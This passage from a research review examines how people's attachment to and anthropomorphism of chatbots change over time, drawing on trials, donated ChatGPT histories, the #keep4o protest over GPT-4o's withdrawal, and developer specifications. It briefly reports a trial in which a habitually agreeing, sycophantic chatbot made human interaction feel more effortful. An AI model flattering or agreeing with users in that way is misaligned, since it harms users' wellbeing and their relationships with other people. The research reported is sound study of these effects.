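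The common account predicts the fall but not the rise. It also doesn't easily explain why ratings of helpfulness hardly changed even as people found the warm versions less charming with use.

Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their agreement rose by 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with the warm versions. But their sense of being connected to the AI and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to habits in which people want something more even as they like it less.

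The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot's charm faded. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the fourth it meant losing the chatbot altogether, so someone whose attachment had not changed could reasonably agree more strongly with the statement. The researchers could have tested this by letting a random half of participants keep their access and telling them so beforehand.

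Participants' behaviour at the end of the month-long study is a second piece of evidence. The researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did so. In a parallel study, 1,506 people received the same offer after a single conversation. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one conversation.

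A goodbye is a phatic message, so this is a rare case in which a social response, and not just a feeling, was more common among people with more experience. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and people willing to sign up for a month may be friendlier to chatbots. A goodbye also means more after twenty conversations than after one, as it does between people. Still, if a month of daily use taught people that there is nobody to say goodbye to, goodbyes should have been less common in the month-long study.

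Participants did not come to see the AI as more of a machine either. After the first week, their view of it as a tool or a friend stayed about the same. Most placed it nearer to a tool, but those with a warm version placed it 14 points closer to a friend. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version also scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI systems are conscious or have feelings, measured by questions such as whether an AI feels pleased when someone thanks it. Because versions were assigned at random, talking to a warm one probably caused this difference. Under the common account, experience should have the opposite effect on beliefs. A single conversation had no lasting effect on them.

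The moderately warm version, rather than the warmest, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. Fang and colleagues similarly found that more humanlike cues don't always produce more attachment. For the same amount of time spent, people who typed to ChatGPT ended up slightly more emotionally dependent on it than people who talked with it aloud, even when its voice was designed to be expressive.

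Averages also conceal how differently people reacted. Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's own trend in liking (how likeable and engaging they found the AI) and in sadness at parting:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness at parting rose | 45% | 23% |
| Sadness at parting fell | 14% | 18% |

Liking rose in about 59% of participants and fell in about 41%. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved counts as much as someone whose ratings rose or fell sharply. Some people near the borders are probably in the wrong group, but no single curve describes these users well. The warm versions made less liking together with more sadness more common, by about one extra person in every 23.

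### Why Mitsuku's users cooled and others did not

| Study | Chatbot | Participants and duration | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croes and Antheunis | Mitsuku | 118 people, seven conversations in three weeks | Social attraction and disclosure fell |
| Skjuve and colleagues | Replika, by choice | 25 people, twelve weeks | Closeness grew gradually, with wide variation |
| Chandra and colleagues | ChatGPT and others | 89 active users, five weeks | Attachment rose, dependence did not |
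| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | 183 people including the word-game group, 21 days | No result on average anthropomorphism |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | 981 people, 28 days | Trust and friendship measured only at the end |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1, warm to cold | 2,028 people, twenty conversations in four weeks | Engagement fell for warm versions and rose for cold ones; feeling understood fell; sadness at parting rose |
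| Hwang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 110 people, four weekly conversations | Most ratings dipped in week 2, then recovered |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A language model | 992 people, five days | Closeness, perceived competence and disclosure rose |

Better models are the obvious explanation for the difference from 2021. Mitsuku's users complained of repetition and nonsensical replies, which are much less common with language models. People can also come to feel close to a language model very quickly. When Kleinert and colleagues passed an AI off as a student, even small talk with it raised closeness by about one point on a nine-point scale in a single session.

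But the participants in Kirk's study were also talking to a language model, and they felt less understood by it every week. People may just take longer to become disappointed with a capable model. The timing of the questions fits this idea, since Akbulut and colleagues covered only the first five days, while Kirk's weekly questions began at the end of the first week. Closeness could rise for some days and then slowly decline, which would fit the results of both studies. A decline after the first week isn't inevitable, however. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that people confided more and more in a social robot over ten conversations in five weeks. A direct test would give some people an old chatbot like Mitsuku and others a language model under the same conditions, but no study in the table did this.

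Memory might explain whether closeness falls or grows, since Mitsuku had so little of it. Two of the trials tested this by giving only some participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations, and memory made surprisingly little difference. In Kirk's study, participants noticed the memory, but it had no effect on how likeable or engaging they found the AI, and it moved their ratings only 3 points along the scale from tool to friend. Akbulut and colleagues found that people grew closer to a chatbot at the same rate whether it remembered them or forgot them overnight.

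Memory did affect what people wrote. Participants in the Akbulut study revealed about one more piece of personal information in the fifth conversation than in the first if the chatbot had a memory, and about 0.6 more if it didn't. Forgetting may also have mattered less than usual in the two trials, because participants discussed topics that were assigned or picked from a list. A chatbot doesn't need yesterday's conversation about setting boundaries to talk sensibly about repairing a friendship today. Forgetting would matter more to someone who comes back every evening to talk about the same divorce.

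The studies also differ in whether people chose to use the chatbot. The Replika users interviewed by Skjuve and colleagues had sought it out, whereas Croes and Antheunis recruited students who might never have talked to Mitsuku otherwise. People who are assigned a chatbot can be indifferent to it. Four weeks after the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, only 22% of those given Replika said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of those given word games. Most of the assigned Replika users would presumably have stopped much earlier if nobody had been paying them. Choice may explain why the interviews found more closeness than the Mitsuku study, but it can't explain the rise in the Akbulut study, whose participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot they hadn't chosen.

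Dropout could make closeness appear to grow, since disappointed users tend to leave. In the Akbulut study, 108 of the 1,107 people who began did not finish. The researchers analysed only people who completed all five sessions, so the rise occurred within the same people. The dropouts' closeness would have had to fall by about 5.5 points each to keep the overall average flat, which is impossible when the average score was only about 4.2.

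The number of Study Bot participants fell from 95 in the second week to 84 in the fourth, while the gap in anthropomorphism shrank by 0.4 points. For dropout alone to explain that change, the eleven who left would have had to rate Study Bot about 3.5 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who stayed. The departure of a few very disappointed people could have contributed to the recovery, but it can't account for most of it.

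Dropout is a much bigger problem over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots at all. The researchers counted these 108 as no longer having any companionship with a chatbot and adjusted statistically for the people who had not answered. A study that interviewed only the remaining 331 about their feelings could easily find stable or growing closeness, even if many of the original users had lost interest.

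The studies also asked about different things, which probably explains more of the disagreement than memory or dropout. Social attraction, closeness, engagement, feeling understood and sadness at parting sound alike, but in Kirk's study the same people's answers to such questions moved in opposite directions over the same month. The study would appear in the table as evidence of growth if it had asked only about sadness, and as evidence of decline, like the Mitsuku study, if it had asked only about feeling understood. None of the other studies used Croes and Antheunis's questions with a language model and reported the change after each conversation, so comparing their results with those from 2021 partly means comparing different questionnaires.

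People may also judge a chatbot against their experience of other people, which can change over time. After five days of AI advice, most groups in the Akbulut study were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week trial with 1,400 Americans, reports this effect in people whose chatbot habitually agreed with them. The trial also included neutral and challenging chatbots and a group with no AI, which most of the other studies lacked. If dealing with people comes to seem like hard work, a chatbot could feel closer by comparison even if it is no better company than before.

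### Who sees more of a person in a chatbot

People who want company tend to anthropomorphise a chatbot more, but lonely people don't necessarily do so. Before their participants knew about the chatbot, Guingrich and Graziano asked them how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Participants also completed a standard loneliness questionnaire. Among the 78 who completed the three weeks with Replika, later anthropomorphism had a correlation of 0.40 with the desire for contact and 0.03 with loneliness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

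Among people who rated word games, the first correlation was only 0.07. It should have been higher there if it came from people who give high answers to every question. The result supports one part of the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism and refines it. People seem to need to want company, as well as lack it, before they anthropomorphize more, and those who have been lonely for a long time may have stopped looking for company.

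Attitudes to AI mattered too. Guingrich and Graziano tested 29 characteristics in two statistical models. One kept 20 characteristics and explained 75% of the differences in anthropomorphism, but with only 78 people that is very likely an overestimate, because a model with so many predictors also fits chance patterns in the sample. The stricter model kept six and explained about a third of the differences. Five of the six were opinions about AI, such as believing that it can plan and act or expecting it to be good for oneself, and the sixth was the desire for contact. It is not surprising that people who already credit AI in general with humanlike abilities also credit Replika with them.

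Wanting contact on day 1 doesn't clearly predict who will come to anthropomorphise Replika more. The correlation between desire for contact and anthropomorphism was 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21. If people who wanted contact had anthropomorphised Replika more and more while the others did so less, the correlation should have kept growing. Differences this small could easily be chance in a group of 78. The simplest reading is that people who wanted contact had higher anthropomorphism scores by the first week and still had them at the end. Guingrich and Graziano have published their data, so others could check whether people with equal scores on day 7 but different desires for contact had different scores by day 21.

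The desire for contact may not be a fixed trait either. The two groups wanted company equally at the start, but on days 7 and 14 the people chatting with Replika wanted it more than those playing word games (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Talking to the chatbot may have briefly increased this desire, which leads people to anthropomorphise it, so the timing of such questions matters. *Connect With Me*, another study of Replika, likewise measured people's need to belong and their general tendency to anthropomorphise before their two weeks with the chatbot, so the conversations could not have influenced those answers.

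Fang and colleagues come closer to predicting change, but in emotional dependence rather than anthropomorphism. They first measured how much people felt they needed the chatbot after a week, when most scored near the bottom of the scale, and again at the end of the study. Among people who were equally dependent after a week, those who had used companion chatbots before the study were slightly more dependent at the end. They may have brought with them a way of relating to chatbots, as Study Bot's users seem to have done, or the needs that made them more dependent may also have led them to companion chatbots.

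People who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT were also more dependent on it by the end of the study. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so longer conversations could have been either a cause or a result of growing dependence. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk for five minutes or thirty.

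## What happens when the chatbot itself changes

ChatGPT changes while users are learning about it. The common account assumes that the machine stays the same, which is roughly true of a vacuum-cleaning robot. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to how its Instant models talk between January and May 2026. In January, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer caveats, and an update two weeks later reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May, OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.5 Instant sound more natural in everyday conversation.

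Someone who started using ChatGPT that January might have learned to skim past a stock phrase just before it disappeared. The model can also change partway through a conversation. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

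An update to a chatbot can counteract the effect of experience in two ways. If it removes familiar patterns, users have new ones to learn and may go back to treating the chatbot as they did at first. If it adds humanlike cues, it can prompt social responses even from people who know chatbots well. Lemaignan and colleagues allowed for surprises that briefly interrupt the decline in a user's social responses, but a product that changes every few weeks might keep interrupting it. So if users stayed equally polite over a year, that wouldn't show that experience has no effect, because the chatbot could have become warmer over the same period and offset it.

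### Three years of donated conversations

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines how both sides of the conversation changed. Three hundred people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them for a small payment. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, with an average of almost two years. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges (a user's message and ChatGPT's reply) from December 2022 to January 2026. The trends cover only January 2023 to October 2025, because too few participants were active in the other months. Unlike WildChat's users, most participants presumably wrote without expecting researchers to read their messages.

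The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, look for humanlike language in ChatGPT's replies and for signs that users were treating ChatGPT as human. GPT-4o flagged 22.5% of the users' messages and 47.1% of ChatGPT's. A message could show several signs. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Sign | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Users' messages** | | |
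| "You" or "your", meaning ChatGPT | 71.7% | 16.1% |
| Politeness markers | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Greetings and other casual messages | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| Slang, fillers or an informal tone | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| **ChatGPT's messages** | | |
| "I" and other claims to be a person | 66.8% | 31.5% |
| Stated feelings, such as "I am glad" | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| Relationship-building, such as "I am so sorry you are going through this" | 9.3% | 4.4% |

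The share of users' messages with at least one sign stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, while the share of ChatGPT's messages with at least one rose from about 30% to about 60%, mostly after mid-2024. Karnam and colleagues conclude that the conversations became more humanlike because of changes in the model rather than in its users.

They call all of these signs anthropomorphism, but the users' signs are at most social responses. The most common one, calling the chatbot "you", is barely even that, because it is hard to avoid when talking to something that answers. "Can you convert this to euros?" counts, and presumably so does an insult like "you useless thing".

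Because "you" dominates the total, users' manners could have changed a lot without anyone noticing. Politeness markers appeared in only 3.9% of messages. If they had halved or doubled in frequency over the three years, the total would have moved by at most four percentage points, well within the ten-point range. A combined count would also hide Zhu and colleagues' finding that WildChat users greeted the chatbot less but kept saying "please". Separate monthly figures for each sign would show these changes.

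The labels are also rough. In a check of 262 exchanges, GPT-4o labeled users' messages correctly 82% of the time. If 22.5% of the messages in that sample really showed a sign, a program that never flagged a message would have been right 77.5% of the time.

The increase in ChatGPT's humanlike language is too large to be explained by noise, but the model didn't necessarily become warmer. The most common sign of humanlike language was "I" and similar wording, which can appear without expressing any feeling, as in "I can also turn this into a table." ChatGPT made many more suggestions of this kind after GPT-4o arrived in May 2024.

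### More companionship, or more messages?

GPT-4o also classified how participants used ChatGPT in each exchange. They used it as an adviser in 47.6% of exchanges, as an assistant in 38.1% and as a companion in 14.2%. The share of participants who had at least one companion-like exchange in a given month rose from about 40% around the time of GPT-4o's release to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

People who write more have more chances to be counted, so this measure can rise without anyone becoming more sociable. If one in every hundred of a person's exchanges is companion-like, that person has about a 40% chance of at least one such exchange in a month with 50 exchanges, and a 70% chance in a month with 120.

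A second measure, the average share of a participant's exchanges that were companion-like, avoids this problem. It rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. That is still a sizeable increase, but participants continued to use ChatGPT mainly as an adviser or assistant. Companion-like conversations also grew to about the same length as the others.

Many of these exchanges may not have been companionship in the usual sense. Role-play was the topic of 43% of them, and it was nearly three times as common with GPT-4o as with GPT-3.5. Someone who asks ChatGPT to play a ship's captain is socializing with a character and may have no particular feelings about ChatGPT. Exchanges about mental health, which made up another 24%, grew by only 19% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

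### Is it the model or the user's experience?

Companionship began to rise when GPT-4o was released. The new model may have caused the rise, but by then the participants had also gained experience and heard more about other people confiding in chatbots. Karnam and colleagues plotted their trends by calendar month, not by how long each person had used ChatGPT, so each month mixes beginners with experienced users. Some people who started later may have wanted company from the beginning.

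These trends can't separate the model's influence from growing familiarity, but the donated histories might, because they record which model wrote each reply. Researchers could compare each person's last few conversations with the old model to their first few with GPT-4o. The person would have gained only a few days of experience in between, so a sudden change in manners would suggest that the model caused it. Researchers could repeat the comparison for August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. If the same people became more sociable at the first switch and less sociable at the second, familiarity would be a poor explanation.

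Researchers would have to compare similar tasks, as with the WildChat users who switched to GPT-4. A company could run a better test by choosing at random which users get a new model first. This is plausible, since OpenAI already runs experiments to decide how long its models should think before answering.

### Features that may bring social responses back

There is better evidence that voice affects how polite people are to chatbots than that it leads people to treat them as companions. The students in Hu's small experiment used more politeness markers when they spoke. In the donated histories, 35.2% of spoken exchanges were companion-like, compared with 13.7% of the rest, but people may choose voice because they feel like chatting. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned voice or text at random, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up no more dependent on it than people who typed.

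Voice can't explain much of the overall growth in companionship either. The average across all exchanges is 14.2%, which means only about 2% of them can have been spoken. Voice could explain more of the growth as it improves. In June 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's voice more realistic pauses and more expressive empathy and sarcasm.

People may confide more in a chatbot that expresses feelings. Participants revealed personal information in 26% of exchanges in which ChatGPT used humanlike language and in 20% of the others. But the confiding may have prompted the humanlike language, since a user who mentions a father's illness is likely to get "I'm so sorry" in reply. The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people became more attached to warm versions of a model than to cold ones, is stronger evidence. However, the versions also differed in other ways, so the effect of expressing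 feelings alone is still unknown.

Follow-up questions from the chatbot have the clearest effect on what people type. In the exchanges that Karnam and colleagues checked for follow-ups, ChatGPT ended about 43% of its replies with a question or suggestion, and participants accepted a little under half of these. The share of conversations in which participants accepted at least one rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. Some of this increase could come from longer conversations, which offer more chances to accept.

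Typing "yes" when ChatGPT offers to make a table may be no more sociable than clicking a button. But the offer also gives people an occasion to type "yes please", which they wouldn't have if ChatGPT stopped after its answer. Users could therefore look more polite when ChatGPT makes more offers, and less polite after OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to cut back on "If you want…", even if they regard ChatGPT the same way as before.

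The evidence is weakest for memory, which did little to make people feel closer to a chatbot in two controlled trials. Shared history does seem to matter to some of a chatbot's most devoted users. Among posts on X that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, Wu found that 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. Nearly two-thirds of those also mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship. These users were protesting against the loss of a model they liked, so their posts don't show whether a better memory would make an indifferent user more sociable.

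### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, long enough for many people to know it well. If experience teaches users that a chatbot is only a tool, they should have reacted to the change much as they would to an update to a spreadsheet program.

Some users reacted to losing GPT-4o as if they had lost a person. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) quotes a user who had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another wished they had been able to say goodbye. A third said using a new model was "like meeting a new person". Reactions were similar in Japan, where one user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said the old model had felt "like a friend of my heart".

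These users had noticed GPT-4o's habits, which fits the common account, and knew them well enough to recognise within hours that a different model was answering. But they took those habits as a personality, and GPT-5 seemed wrong to them because it didn't share them. Learning how a chatbot behaves can apparently strengthen an attachment as well as weaken it.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt among users, partly over the newer model's colder personality. But the newer models may have been no less empathetic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, states in its title that the difference lay elsewhere. Users may have missed a particular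 style, or just the one they were used to.

Researchers have studied the protest through posts with the hashtag #keep4o:

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6 to 14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Posts about attachment or the relationship | 27% of all posts | 37% of the posts that gave a reason |

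The two percentages in the last row aren't directly comparable. Only about 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason. Of all the interpretable posts, 15% cited trust or the relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

Many protesters had other complaints. In about 13% of the posts in Lai's sample, users said they depended on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and some of these posts also expressed attachment. Other users objected to losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced", about half also included demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the rest. People protest in much the same way when a company redesigns an app, so this anger isn't good evidence of a social response to the chatbot.

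The protesters were also a tiny minority of users. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so even Wu's larger sample contains fewer than one account for every 100,000 weekly users. But most people who miss a chatbot don't post about it, and those who do may exaggerate for an audience.

In January 2026, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This probably understates its popularity, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Some of the people who chose it presumably wanted it for creative writing and felt no attachment to it.

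The grief over GPT-4o's withdrawal shows that experience doesn't make everyone indifferent, assuming that at least some of the grieving users had used the model for a long time. The protest doesn't show how a typical user changes, because people who no longer cared had no reason to join it. To find that out, researchers would need to ask a random sample of long-term users the same questions before and after the switch.

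The protest also changed the chatbot. OpenAI said that feedback from some subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Millions of people who had never asked for a warmer ChatGPT then encountered cues that a vocal minority had helped to choose.

### How humanlike developers want their models to seem

OpenAI's public statements show it trying to make ChatGPT warm without making people depend on it. The company's post *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* notes that people name their cars and feel sorry for robot vacuums, but that ChatGPT differs from these objects because it replies. It can also recall what users have told it and mirror their tone, which the post acknowledges may feel like companionship to someone who is lonely.

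OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" (OpenAI, 2025). According to the release notes, that version also introduced a rule called "Respect real-world ties". The rule allows for users who see ChatGPT as a kind of companion, but discourages language or behaviour that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models.

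A chatbot could follow that rule and still say "I'm glad that helped". OpenAI is concerned with how humanlike behaviour affects people, and it lets users choose much of the chatbot's manner. By January 2026, users could choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The company went further in October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules so that style could depend more on users' preferences. Two people using the same model on the same day may therefore encounter different social cues, and a study that records only the model's name will miss this difference.

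The new version also covers memory. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should adapt to what it knows about a user and, where possible, do so silently or naturally. Friends rarely announce that they are remembering something, so the rule could make ChatGPT seem more humanlike, though that isn't its stated purpose.

These are statements of intent. OpenAI warns that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so researchers still have to check what responses users receive.

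Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI played down kindness and love of humanity in the new version, and objects to treating them as matters of style. He contrasts the Model Spec's rules for action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic also goes beyond calling Claude a tool, since it banned needless cruelty out of caution about Claude's possible moral status. If Claude shows users a consistent character, they may find it more like a person the better they know it. But a consistent character is also a pattern, and some users may come to see it as another stock response.
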